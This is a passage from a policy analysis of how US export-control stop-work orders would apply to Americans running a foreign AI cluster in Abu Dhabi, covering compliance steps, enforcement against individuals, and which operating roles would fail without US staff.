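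According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers. Commerce had not asked for that, since American users needed no license. But Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, and Commerce had threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who might have been needed to fix the problem.

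The letter used export controls in the usual way, treating the models as an item and restricting which foreigners could have them, not what Americans could do. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identified two legal grounds for it, ECRA's power to put interim controls on emerging technologies and a section of the EAR on items that might reach foreign military intelligence services. Neither ground is section 744.6, so the letter doesn't help BIS show that it may forbid Americans to work at a data center. Lutnick signed the letter himself, whereas the October 2022 rule describes notice by the Deputy Assistant Secretary as the pattern in the EAR's other is-informed provisions. A court would be unlikely to void a letter because the signer was too senior, but BIS could avoid the argument by having both officials sign.

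The case is more useful as evidence of how a company behaves. Anthropic obeyed within hours on a Friday evening while saying publicly that the order was a mistake. By Monday its technical staff were in Washington negotiating with Commerce, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An American company with its executives and most of its business in the United States will probably respond to a stop-work order the same way, but Khazna, or an American who has made her career in Abu Dhabi, might not. And Anthropic could obey by switching off its own service, which is much easier than taking people out of a site that others own.

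The government loosened the order in stages. On June 26 a second letter removed the license requirement for Mythos 5 for the organizations listed in an annex. The change also applied to those organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The letter did not cover Fable 5. By July 1 Commerce had withdrawn the June 12 controls altogether. Lutnick explained the withdrawal by saying that BIS had evaluated the risks the models "now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

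The government also faced political pressure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the shutdown had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. A congressional letter of June 18, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), questioned the new use of export control powers. A customer with employees in Canada also sued to have the directive set aside. Nobody outside the government can say how much this pressure affected the decision. Officials should still expect pressure within days of an order that cuts off hospitals and allied governments, and should have the exemptions ready before signing it.

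### What a company's lawyers do first

Suppose the order reaches Oracle on a Friday evening and covers anyone who helps operate the Abu Dhabi cluster. The lawyers record when it arrived, because from then on the company is acting with knowledge of the order. Then they work out who is covered.

Listing the US persons on staff is easy in the United States, because everyone working there is one, whatever passport they hold. It is harder abroad. A local office in Abu Dhabi, for example, may have only the passport an employee used to get a residence visa. If that passport is British, nothing in the file shows that the employee was born in Boston and is also American.

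ASML's 2022 freeze shows how a company can miss people. According to TechCentral, ASML's US management announced the freeze in an e-mail to employees in the United States. Americans on ASML's staff in the Netherlands were also US persons and would have needed separate instructions, which ASML may well have sent.

Next the company suspends the people on the list from the covered work. It doesn't need to dismiss them and can move them to other sites. ASML told its staff to stop helping "directly or indirectly". This wording is sensible because an engineer barred from repairing a server can still tell a colleague how to do it. Managers also belong on the list if the order covers approving deliveries.

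The company should cut remote access at about the same time, or a suspended engineer may log in out of habit. It has to close personal accounts and change shared passwords and, if the order binds the company as well as its people, block support staff in other countries. Searching for employees' names would miss software that runs automatically. If a program in Texas restarts failed jobs in Abu Dhabi, Oracle is still helping to operate the cluster even after all its American staff have stopped working on it.

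Finally, the lawyers apply for a license. BIS accepts applications for Americans' work through its ordinary online system, where the applicant marks the job as a "reexport" and enters "U.S. person activity" as its special purpose. The system was not built for emergencies. In 2022 BIS expected the main part of its notice to US persons to add five applications a year, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the agency now processes applications more slowly on average. If BIS knows in advance that it wants certain people to keep working, it can send their license with the order. It did something similar in 2022, when it authorized some companies to continue operations in China. BIS did not publish those authorizations, so the companies' suppliers had to ask them for copies.

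### Temporary general licenses

A temporary general license lets anyone who meets its terms do otherwise forbidden work for a limited time without applying for a license of their own. BIS writes it into the regulations, so companies can read it on the same day as the order. The 2022 license ran from October 21 to April 7, 2023. It let companies from outside China and certain other countries keep using Chinese plants to assemble, test and distribute advanced chips for customers elsewhere. The companies had to keep a record of every recipient's name and address.

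That license covered only items and gave no extra time to Americans servicing machines at advanced Chinese plants. A separate clause let goods already in transit on October 7 complete the journey if they were exported by November 7, but no clause did the same for an engineer halfway through a repair. Unfinished work matters more at a data center, because people may have to save customers' data and shut down power and cooling in the right order.

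A license for a safe shutdown would list the permitted tasks and set an end date. It might allow Americans to stop jobs, copy customers' files and power down equipment, but not to start new jobs or replace failed processors. It should also specify whether they may train their replacements. The order should state that the temporary license applies despite section 744.6's bar on license exceptions.

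Two periods would probably work better than one. The shutdown tasks might need a week, while work on fire alarms and emergency power could continue for as long as anyone is in the building. The end dates should not be set too far out. A temporary license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) ran from November 17, 2023, to January 1, 2026, and an order that gave an operator two years to replace its American staff would have little effect.

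If the host has seized the cluster, a general license is riskier, because the host could use the permitted tasks as a reason to keep Americans at work. BIS could instead license named people for particular jobs and end each license when the job is done.

### How compliance fails

Unclear wording is the failure BIS can do most to prevent. Most questions companies would ask about an Abu Dhabi order are predictable, such as whether it covers the whole campus or one building, whether a software update counts as servicing, and what happens to an American who is only passing through. BIS could publish the answers with the order and keep a phone line open through the first weekend. It could also ask one or two trusted operators to read the draft in confidence, though more people would then know about the order in advance.

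Companies over-comply partly because an order's wording is unclear and partly because sorting people is difficult. Uncertainty about which plants the rule covered led to the blanket freeze at ASML that Whalen reported. Anthropic's instruction was clear enough, but the company could not carry it out without suspending access for everyone. An order should therefore use a category that the company can check. Oracle can find out who its employees are far more easily than Anthropic could find out its users' nationalities, so a US-person order should need less guesswork. An order that depended on the nationality of the cluster's customers would bring the problem back. After the June letter, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider controls for checking users' nationality. Most cloud companies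 have never needed such controls.

Over-compliance is sometimes acceptable. If the US government wants a training run stopped immediately, it loses little when the company also stops three others. Over-compliance becomes a problem when it leaves the control room unstaffed. Unless the order clearly allows the engineer who monitors the cooling system to stay, a company that fears penalties will recall her along with the engineer who runs the training job.

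The company's records may also be too poor for any order to work well. Subcontractors and staffing agencies employ many of the people at a large site, and the operator may know them only as names on a badge list. Some Americans don't think of themselves as American because they were born in the United States to foreign parents and left as babies. An employer that asks everyone to declare their status will find most of these people if they have no reason to hide it, but wanting to keep their jobs gives them a reason.

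The hardest problem to fix is a host state that forbids companies to comply. Since 1996 the European Union has barred its companies from obeying certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran, and since 2021 China has had rules that let it order companies not to comply with foreign laws it considers unjustified. No Emirati law of this kind is known, but even without one the government could declare the cluster essential infrastructure and order its staff to remain, or G42 could sue any operator that left. If Oracle has an Emirati subsidiary, the subsidiary would have to follow the local order while its parent in Texas had to follow the American one.

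In that position, a company's best option may be to act from outside the country. Even if Emirati police stop an engineer at the airport, Oracle can still close an account from Texas. BIS could grant short licenses to people whom the host won't let leave, so that they don't break American law by doing what they are forced to do. It could also use a stop-work order to threaten the host with the consequences listed in its November 2026 rule for countries that tolerate evasion of that rule, which include import restrictions and bans on exports to the companies involved.

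Telling the Emirati government first might avoid the conflict, especially if the order allows for a safe shutdown and spares the hospitals. But a day's warning would also give the owner time to copy a model or change the passwords. The warning is probably worth giving if the order pauses an American company's own run. If Washington already suspects that the host means to take the cluster, the operators should cut their remote access before anyone tells the Emirati government.

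## Enforcing the order against people who stay

Oracle and OpenAI would probably obey a stop-work order quickly, but an American engineer whom Khazna hired directly might not. Suppose she has lived in Abu Dhabi for fifteen years, her children go to school there, and Khazna offers to double her salary if she ignores the order. She would risk prison under US law, but the US government's actual power to punish her would depend mostly on where she lives, where she keeps her money and whether she wants to return to the United States.

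### Penalties and proof

Under ECRA, a person who willfully violates the EAR faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. BIS can also impose a civil penalty without a criminal trial, up to $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported the increase to $374,474, and Baker McKenzie explains that the figure did not rise for 2026 because a government shutdown left officials without the data for the usual inflation adjustment.

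Violating sanctions under IEEPA carries the same maximum criminal penalty as violating the EAR and almost the same maximum civil penalty, $377,700. Since 2024 the government has had ten years to bring a sanctions case, but it still has only five to bring one under the EAR.

BIS could count each repair as a separate violation, so a year of work at the cluster could in theory produce a penalty many times the engineer's salary. If she doesn't pay, the government can sue her in federal court and try to collect from her American bank account or house. If everything she owns is in the Emirates, the government would have to ask an Emirati court for help, and courts rarely enforce another country's penalties.

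BIS can usually penalize an unlicensed shipment without showing that the exporter knew a license was required. The weapons prohibitions in section 744.6 are harder to enforce because they depend on knowledge, but a personal is-informed notice removes most of that difficulty. Once BIS has told the engineer that she needs a license to work on the cluster, it doesn't have to prove that she knew what the cluster was for.

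To convict an American who stays of a crime, prosecutors must show that she acted willfully. Courts have generally taken this to mean she knew her conduct was unlawful, even if she couldn't have named the regulation. Publishing the order in the Federal Register makes it legally binding on her, but a jury won't accept that as proof that she read it. American companies could therefore give a copy to every American they know at the site, including those with other employers, and record who received it. The US embassy could send the order to Americans who have registered there. These warnings would cost almost nothing, and a prosecution might fail without them.

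Prosecutors would also need evidence that she kept working after the order took effect. She might provide it by logging in to an American supplier's support portal or asking Nvidia for a replacement part.

### Measures that don't need a trial

BIS can deny a person's export privileges. A denial order bars her from taking part in any transaction involving items subject to the EAR, and bars everyone else from supplying her with such items. Nvidia servers are subject to the EAR, so she would struggle to do her job without breaking the order. If BIS believes a violation is imminent, it can issue a temporary denial order, normally for up to 180 days, without hearing her side first. It could probably do this in days, while a prosecution would take years.

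Denial of export privileges is an ordinary penalty for companies. In February 2026, according to Dibble, the chip-tool maker Applied Materials settled a case about illegal reexports to China for $252.5 million and a three-year denial. BIS often suspends such denials as long as the company complies with the settlement. Nobody in the Emirates would enforce a denial order against a person in Abu Dhabi, so its effect would depend on her employer's fear of BIS.

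The employer is often easier to pressure than the employee. ECRA forbids anyone, including a foreign company, to induce or aid a violation, so Khazna would break US law by paying her to defy the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could also put Khazna on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that can't receive items subject to the EAR without a license. In its 2025 statement on AI training, BIS warned that it can list foreign parties for acting against US security interests even without a violation.

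The Entity List restricts items, not labor, so listing Khazna would not by itself forbid Americans to work there. The threat of listing would give Khazna a reason to dismiss an American engineer who stayed, if it still hoped to buy American chips. The threat would be much weaker if the host country had already seized the cluster and lost its supply of those chips. Carrying it out would also hurt any American companies that were still tenants, because they depend on Khazna's buildings.

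The State Department can revoke a passport if its holder is wanted on a federal felony warrant. It can also do so if her activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy, a power the Supreme Court upheld in 1981 against a former CIA officer. Revocation wouldn't end her citizenship, so she would still be a US person. It would make her Emirati residence permit harder to keep, since the permit normally requires a valid passport, but a government that wanted her to stay could overlook that requirement. A British-American could use her British passport instead.

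Revoking passports in the first weeks could backfire, because some people still at the site may be trying to leave. The State Department can issue a passport valid only for the trip home, and it would need to have these ready.

### Extradition

The United States has no extradition treaty with the Emirates, but the Emirates could still surrender or deport someone if it wanted to. In July 2026, the Irish crime boss Daniel Kinahan lost his last attempt to avoid extradition from the country (*Daniel Kinahan fails in final bid to prevent extradition from UAE*, The Irish Times, 2026). Ireland, however, had signed an extradition treaty with the Emirates in 2024, and the charge was directing organized crime, which governments generally want to punish.

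An engineer who kept a state-backed data center running would probably not be committing a crime in the Emirates, and the government might be the one asking her to do it. The Emirates would be more likely to cooperate with the United States if the order only paused an American company's training run and she had tried to continue it against her employer's wishes. Even then, canceling her residence permit would be quicker than extraditing her.

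She would be at greater risk of arrest when she traveled. More than 100 countries have extradition treaties with the United States. Prosecutors can also keep an indictment sealed, so she might not know about the warrant until police arrested her at an airport.

### No known penalty under the 2022 rule

No individual is known to have been fined or imprisoned for breaking the US-person provision of the October 2022 chip rule, and the record doesn't settle why. Americans may have obeyed it, since many left their jobs or their tasks within weeks and foreign companies had good reasons to move them away from covered work. It may also be that BIS cannot see violations inside Chinese plants, or that its cases are still under investigation.

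David Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that individuals as well as companies would face tougher penalties, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026). Until BIS brings a case against someone who stays, officials have to use prosecutions under other laws to estimate how strong the threat is.

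### The Emirati hacking program

The closest case was in Abu Dhabi. From about 2009, an American company helped an Emirati government agency with hacking and other cyber work, under approvals from the State Department, which licenses arms exports and "defense services". Around the start of 2016, the Emirates moved the contract to a local competitor. Press reports identify the companies as CyberPoint and DarkMatter, though the Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* doesn't name them.

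The Emirati company lacked the expertise to do the hacking, so it hired managers from the American one at higher pay. They kept working in the same building, at the same terminals. Among them were Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, all former members of the US military. Before they moved, their old employer told them in writing and in person that Americans needed a license to do this work lawfully, but they did not apply for one. They also recruited former colleagues, and their group later built a system that could break into a smartphone without its owner touching anything.

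Prosecutors charged the three men with conspiring to break arms-export rules and to commit computer and access-device fraud, according to The Hill's *Former U.S. operatives agree to $1.68M settlement over mercenary hacking charges*. Neither charge was under the EAR. In September 2021 the men admitted the facts and agreed to cooperate and to pay $750,000, $600,000 and $335,000. In return, the government agreed to drop the case after three years if they complied.

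Each man's fine equaled what he had earned from the Emirati company after US income tax. A fine that only takes back someone's pay is a weak deterrent if he expects a small chance of being caught. The other terms probably hurt more. The men had to leave any job with Emirati security bodies within 60 days and could never work for them again. They lost the right to hold a US security clearance, and the Emirati government could not reimburse them for the fines without the prosecutors' consent. Each also agreed not to fight extradition from any country if he broke the agreement and the US government prosecuted him.

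The timing of the case is discouraging for a stop-work order. The men changed employers in January 2016 and didn't settle until more than five and a half years later. A clear warning from their old employer made the case much easier to prove, but it didn't stop them from taking the new jobs.

### Daniel Duggan

Daniel Duggan, a former US Marine pilot, moved to Australia in 2002. American prosecutors accuse him of being paid about 88,000 Australian dollars ($61,000) to train Chinese military pilots in South Africa without a license between 2009 and 2012. He denies it. The charges are one count of conspiracy, two violations of arms-export law and one count of conspiring to launder money, according to Baird Maritime's *Former US Marine pilot accused of training Chinese military loses extradition appeal*. Three of the four carry up to 20 years in prison. As in the hacking case, prosecutors relied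 on arms-export law rather than the EAR.

Australian police arrested him in October 2022 at the United States' request, soon after he returned from several years in China. His indictment had been under seal for about five years. Australia's attorney-general approved his extradition in December 2024, and a Federal Court judge dismissed his appeal on April 16, 2026.

On December 4, 2026, officials took an ex-Marine accused of training Chinese pilots from prison to Sydney airport for extradition to the United States, but his lawyers got an emergency court order that sent him back. They argue that Australia missed a 60-day legal deadline for removing him. The order bars the government from surrendering him before 5 p.m. on December 11, the day of the next hearing, according to The Straits Times' *US extradition of ex-Marine accused of training Chinese pilots halted* (2026).

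Duggan has spent more than four years in prison without a trial, over work that allegedly paid him $61,000. That should frighten anyone who wants to live in a country with close ties to Washington. But the case also shows that extradition can be slow even when an allied government agrees to it.

His lawyers argued that the extradition treaty required "dual criminality", meaning that his conduct had to be a crime in Australia too. The court found that Australian law did not require this in his case. Courts in other countries might decide differently, and few countries punish their own citizens for helping a foreign data center. An American engineer arrested in Britain for violating a stop-work order could argue that she had done nothing Britain treats as a crime.

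### Dimitri Simes and Virgil Griffith

One sanctions case comes closer to punishing employment itself. In September 2024 the Justice Department announced charges against Dimitri Simes, a Russian-born American who presented programs for Channel One, a Russian state broadcaster. Treasury had sanctioned the broadcaster in 2022. Prosecutors said he kept working for it and received more than $1 million, a car with a driver and money for a Moscow apartment. They charged him under IEEPA and with a related count of money laundering. He was in Russia at the time, and no trial is known to have taken place.

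By contrast, Virgil Griffith, an American programmer who lived in Singapore, went to prison under the same statute. He gave a talk in North Korea in 2019 about using cryptocurrency to avoid sanctions, and FBI agents arrested him that November when he flew to Los Angeles. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 63 months in 2022 and later shortened the term.

Griffith supplied advice and Simes supplied his labor, so IEEPA can clearly reach Americans' services even when no goods change hands. Their cases ended differently because Simes stayed in his country of residence, which would not extradite him, while Griffith returned to the United States.

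### Giving up citizenship

An American can also legally stop being a US person by renouncing citizenship. Two heads of technology companies that matter to US export policy have done so.

Peng Xiao, the chief executive of G42, confirmed at a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023 that he had given up his US citizenship to become an Emirati (Gordon, 2023, *The UAE's leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*). He had come to the country almost nine years earlier and described his move as answering "a call to action from this nation". He didn't mention export controls, so his case shows only that a senior technologist may be willing to change nationality and that the Emirates will grant citizenship to such a person.

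Gerald Yin's change of citizenship is more clearly connected to the 2022 rule. Yin founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC, whose annual reports listed him as a US citizen for 2022 and as Chinese for 2024, according to Caixin Global (2026), which links the change to the controls. AMEC published the later report in April 2025, so he may have taken up to two and a half years after the rule to change status. In January 2026 the company disclosed that he would sell shares to meet tax obligations following the change (Li, 2026, *AMEC chairman plans share sale after restoring Chinese citizenship*). It is unclear whether he owed the tax to China or to the United States.

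Two senior colleagues at AMEC with US citizenship resigned instead, citing personal reasons, according to Yang in *AMEC senior executives with US citizenship resign, sparking concern*.

To renounce US citizenship, an American normally appears in person before a US consular officer in a foreign country and swears an oath. Getting an appointment can take weeks or longer, and the State Department can then take months to review the case and issue a certificate. The fee was $2,350 for many years. In 2023 the department proposed cutting it to $450, so the current fee may be different.

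The United States taxes some people who give up their citizenship as if they had sold everything they own the day before. The rule applies to people who have a net worth of at least $2 million, whose average annual US income tax over the previous five years exceeded a threshold ($206,000 for those leaving in 2025), or who can't certify that they complied with US tax law for those five years. Those leaving in 2025 paid no tax on the first $890,000 of gain. There are exceptions, mainly for some people who held two nationalities from birth. An engineer with modest savings might owe nothing, while a founder with a large block of shares might owe millions.

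A stop-work order with five days' notice would therefore take effect before most people could renounce their citizenship at an embassy. But an American also loses her citizenship if she voluntarily becomes a citizen of another country, intending to give up her American citizenship. Duggan gave up his US citizenship in the process of becoming Australian, according to CBS News' *Former U.S. Marine pilot accused of training Chinese aviators loses extradition appeal* (2026). Since 2021, Emirati law has allowed the government to naturalize selected scientists and specialists. If the government wanted to keep ten American engineers at a seized cluster, it could offer them citizenship within days. The State Department might take months to certify the loss of US citizenship, but the loss would date from the naturalization.

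Permanent residents can stop being US persons more easily than citizens can, by filing a form to give up their green cards. Long-term residents face the same exit tax as citizens.

Giving up citizenship doesn't cancel earlier violations. Gericke stopped being a US citizen in February 2017, yet his settlement in the hacking case covered his pay until November 2018. The settlement is limited evidence about export law, because he agreed to its terms and the computer-fraud charge could apply to a person of any nationality. A former citizen becomes a US person again whenever she visits the United States. BIS could also deny her export privileges, because a denial order can name a foreigner.

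### Who has the most to lose

The threat of prosecution is strongest for people who intend to go home. A thirty-year-old engineer on a two-year posting needs to be able to enter the United States, work there and pass a background check. Even a small chance of a felony charge could outweigh a large bonus from Khazna. People with American assets risk more, because a US court can reach a house in Ohio or a brokerage account in New York. Employees of American companies also have reason to obey because their employer can suspend their access and dismiss them long before BIS opens a case.

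Americans who have settled abroad have less to fear from enforcement, especially if they have a second passport, family in the Gulf, savings outside the United States and an employer who will pay their fines. Some of the most experienced engineers probably fit this description, because they have been abroad the longest. People who have already lost a career in the United States may also have little left to lose. Charles Lieber, a former Harvard chemist, was convicted in 2021 of lying to federal investigators about payments from China and of tax offenses. He served two days in prison and six months of house arrest. He now directs a state-funded brain research institute in Shenzhen, according to The Standard's *Convicted former Harvard scientist rebuilds brain computer lab in China* (2026). His case did not involve export controls, and his sentence does not appear to have prevented the move.

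Some people will stay at first and change their minds when the bonus doesn't arrive or the risk becomes clearer. Officials should avoid giving them the impression that it is too late to leave. BIS generally reduces penalties for people who report their own violations. The notice could promise not to penalize anyone who stops work within 30 days and tells BIS what they did, unless they helped seize the site. That might persuade more engineers to leave than a prosecution five years later, and BIS would also learn who was still inside and what they were running.

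## What stops at the cluster when Americans leave

A foreign AI cluster may keep running even if every American working there obeys a stop-work order. Writers on AI policy disagree about how likely that is. Some think American companies and their staff keep control of a cluster wherever it is, while others think whoever controls the site can run it.

### The dispute over control

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for control through companies. The researchers gathered public reports on 775 data center projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 percent of them, or 48 percent weighted by investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the weighted share was 56 percent. They argue that Washington has a legal claim on these operators wherever they work, so it could have them keep records,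 check what customers do and enforce rules on chips that have already left the country. The figures are rough because the researchers stopped collecting data in 2024, before the Gulf deals, and could not identify an operator for projects with 36 percent of the investment.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, makes the argument more cautiously in an article carried by KVIA, a Texas television station. He says the risks are smaller if American technology companies control and operate the data centers than if the chips go straight to Saudi or Emirati companies. The Middle East Institute's *AI, the Gulf, and the US* argues that the United States will probably gain if it secures the cloud systems and firmware (the software built into the machines) that the chips depend on. War on the Rocks, a defense policy site, points to Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in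 G42, which came with an American board seat. White House officials credited the deal with pushing G42 to unwind its ties with Huawei.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in 2024 in *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He warned that Gulf dictatorships could physically seize the data centers and use them to build and run artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of work), or might get their way just by hinting that they would. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, warns that without continuing US leverage the Gulf projects could end up "technically American, but strategically unaligned".

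Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made a similar case in ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal*. He was answering David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who negotiated the Gulf deals. Sacks had said that an auditor could check on the chips by visiting a data center and counting server racks, but that count doesn't show who is using them. Mowshowitz also doubted that buying American chips ties a country to American software, because a programmer can often switch a program to a different AI model by changing a few lines of code. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* contrasts AI chips, which can run whatever model their owner chooses, with Huawei's 5G telephone equipment, which works only with Huawei's software.

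The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Winter-Levy said in Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* that the United States could withdraw chip licenses, but that the Gulf states could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* suggests they might do so if AI became important enough that they felt they needed more control over it. Richardson and colleagues accept that a legal claim on an operator gives a government real control only if the government can enforce the claim and the company cooperates.

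Much of the remaining disagreement comes from confusing the power to stop a cluster with the power to run it. The Emirates could stop Stargate UAE by cutting the electricity, as Mowshowitz points out, and Oracle could probably stop much of it by closing accounts. Running it takes people in several different jobs at once, so an official has to work out which of those jobs the host could still do immediately after the Americans left.

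### Power and cooling

Electricians, mechanics and control-room operators keep power and coolant flowing to the servers. Software normally runs the pumps and chillers, so if the whole crew left, their absence might go unnoticed for some hours. Trouble would start with the first unattended fault, such as a tripped breaker or a leaking pipe. The chips planned for Stargate UAE are liquid-cooled and packed very close together, so they overheat and shut themselves down within minutes if the coolant stops.

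Damage to this equipment can disable a site for a long time. When Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in March, water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Amazon had its own engineers and six months to work on the problem, but in September it said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its Emirati zones, according to EnterpriseAM.

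A stop-work order would probably have little effect on this role in Abu Dhabi. Khazna, the site's developer, already operates 29 data centers in the country, according to the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*. Emirati officials can also direct state-owned utilities to give AI sites priority for electricity, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

### Hardware repair

Technicians replace failed chips, power supplies, cables and hoses, and in a large cluster parts fail often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 Nvidia B200 chips, counts 17 failures in 55 days. It also cites Meta's experience with its Llama 3 model, in which training on up to 16,384 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Another estimate it cites is that a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure roughly every 30 minutes.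 Scaling Meta's rate to 100,000 chips gives the same result, so the two figures may not be independent. Scaling the rate from the 504 chips gives a failure about every 24 minutes.

A cluster of 100,000 chips is about the size of the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi. Lennart Heim, an AI computing researcher quoted by ChinaTalk, calculated that the full 5 GW campus could support up to 2.5 million B200s, or 100,000 per 200 MW. The GB300 systems planned for the site use more power per chip, so the first 200 MW will probably support somewhat fewer.

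Most of these failures don't destroy a chip. Often a restart clears the fault, or the software moves the work to a spare machine. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to absorb failures. With that many spares, a cluster could run for weeks without a repair crew before its users noticed, but after some months the shortage of working machines would become obvious.

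### Network and cluster software

During a large training run, the chips work in step and constantly exchange results, so one bad connection can stop the whole job. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that each month at Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, 0.057 percent of the links between servers and their nearest switches fail, and a single training job crashes once or twice. At that rate, a cluster with 100,000 such links would have about two link failures a day.

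Replacing a faulty network cable takes little skill, but finding it requires people who know how the network fits together, especially if the link drops out for a moment and then recovers. The same people usually manage user accounts, security updates and the software that assigns machines to jobs. If they left, the cluster might run for days or weeks while faults accumulated.

A cluster could stop within hours if it depends on systems in the United States. An American cloud company may manage accounts and software for many sites centrally. If Oracle withdrew those services, customers in Abu Dhabi might be unable to log in even though every machine was working. Before drafting an order, an official should ask Oracle what would still work at the Abu Dhabi site without its American systems.

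Core42, G42's computing arm, already has some of the necessary skills. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* reports that Core42 operates AI chips in Khazna's data centers and in the United States and Africa. According to EnterpriseAM, its site at Lake Mariner in New York is growing from 18 MW to 60 MW, which is still much smaller than the first block in Abu Dhabi. Core42's staff in New York are US persons, so a broad order would bar them from helping their colleagues in Abu Dhabi, even by phone. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that G42 is short of talent and capacity compared with the large American cloud companies.

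### The training team

The people who run a training job don't have to be near the machines, and at American developers many of them work in California. They choose the data and settings, start the job, monitor whether the model is learning and decide what to do when it isn't.

They also restart the training job from its last saved copy when a machine fails, which gets harder as the cluster grows. Some systems take 30 to 40 minutes to save a copy to remote storage and do it every three hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*. If a 100,000-chip cluster failed at random about every half hour, a job that saved every three hours would have roughly a 1 in 400 chance of reaching its next save. Training at that scale therefore requires software that saves often, detects bad machines and restarts without them. A team without that software could still train a smaller model on part of the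 cluster, since a job on 10,000 chips would fail only about once every five hours.

Good software also lets a run continue for a while without its team. Training Meta's earlier model OPT-175B on 992 chips took more than 105 restarts, about one every 14 hours. By the time of Llama 3, Meta had automated most of this work, and it reported that only three interruptions in 54 days of training required significant manual intervention, or one every 18 days. At the same rate per chip, a 100,000-chip run would need help about every three days. This is a crude estimate from one company's experience, and Meta still had technicians replacing broken parts. It suggests that an abandoned run would last days or perhaps a few weeks. It might also keep going after it had stopped producing anything useful, because nobody would be checking the results.

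None of this matters if the order simply tells an American company to end its own run.

### How many people, and how many Americans

Microsoft reports that it has almost 1,000 full-time employees and related staff in the Emirates, from 40 nationalities, including nearly 100 engineers. The total covers all of the company's operations in the country and doesn't show how many of the staff are American. Microsoft said in 2025 that a single large site, its first AI data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, would need about 500 full-time staff.

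Americans are probably rare among the electricians and mechanics at an Emirati site. Roughly 50,000 of the Emirates' more than 10 million residents are American. Nearly nine-tenths of residents are foreigners, many of them from South Asia. The American share must be higher among software engineers at American companies, though the war may have lowered it. According to the Carnegie Endowment, some data center developers in the region have changed their rules on working in person.

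Whether an order would cover employees of the American AI laboratories depends more on where they work than on their nationality. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI researchers, found that in 2022 roughly 38 percent of the top researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, about the same share as had done so in the United States. The figures don't record citizenship, but many of these researchers were probably foreign nationals. An order would still cover every member of a training team in San Francisco, but it would cover a foreign colleague in the London office only through the employer.

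At the site, too, an official needs to know who employs each group, which may be harder to learn than it was a year ago. Leber and colleagues say the US government has had less visibility into Gulf sites since it lifted most licensing requirements for the Emirates in July.

### The day after at an invented cluster

Suppose that n people work in a role, that a share u of them are US persons, and that the role needs at least m people to function. When the US persons leave, n(1 − u) people remain, and the role fails if that number is less than m.

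| Role | Staff (n) | US persons (u) | Smallest workable crew (m) | Remaining | Margin | How soon an empty role would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | 120 | 5% | 70 | 114 | 44 to spare | Hours |
| Hardware repair | 60 | 15% | 30 | 51 | 21 to spare | Weeks to months |
| Network and cluster software | 40 | 60% | 20 | 16 | 4 missing | Days to weeks, or hours if the site depends on US systems |
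| Training team | 50 | 80% | 25 | 10 | 15 missing | Days to weeks |

In this example, the owner could keep the building cool and the machines repaired but could not continue the training run. That fits both Aschenbrenner's warning about the site itself and the other side's confidence that the most skilled work would stop.

The shortage is worse on the training team than among the network engineers. The 16 network engineers who remain could cover the work of 20 by working 50 hours a week instead of 40, which people can keep up for a while, especially for extra pay. The ten people left on the training team would each have to work 100 hours a week to cover the work of 25. An owner who wanted the run to continue would therefore look for training staff first, and how long the order worked would depend on how quickly the owner found them.

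The formula also shows how precise the inputs need to be. A role fails when the share of US persons is greater than 1 − m/n, which with these numbers is 42 percent for power and cooling and 50 percent for each of the other roles. The network team fails whether Americans make up 60 or 70 percent of it, so an official doesn't need to know which figure is right. But the official does need to know if the share is closer to 45 percent, because then 22 people would remain and the team could carry on.

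The result for hardware repair depends on who employs the technicians. If the Abu Dhabi branch of an American company employed 40 of the 60, and the order bound the company, at most 20 of the 30 needed would remain. The training team could also lose more people than the table shows, and would lose all 50 if they worked from California.

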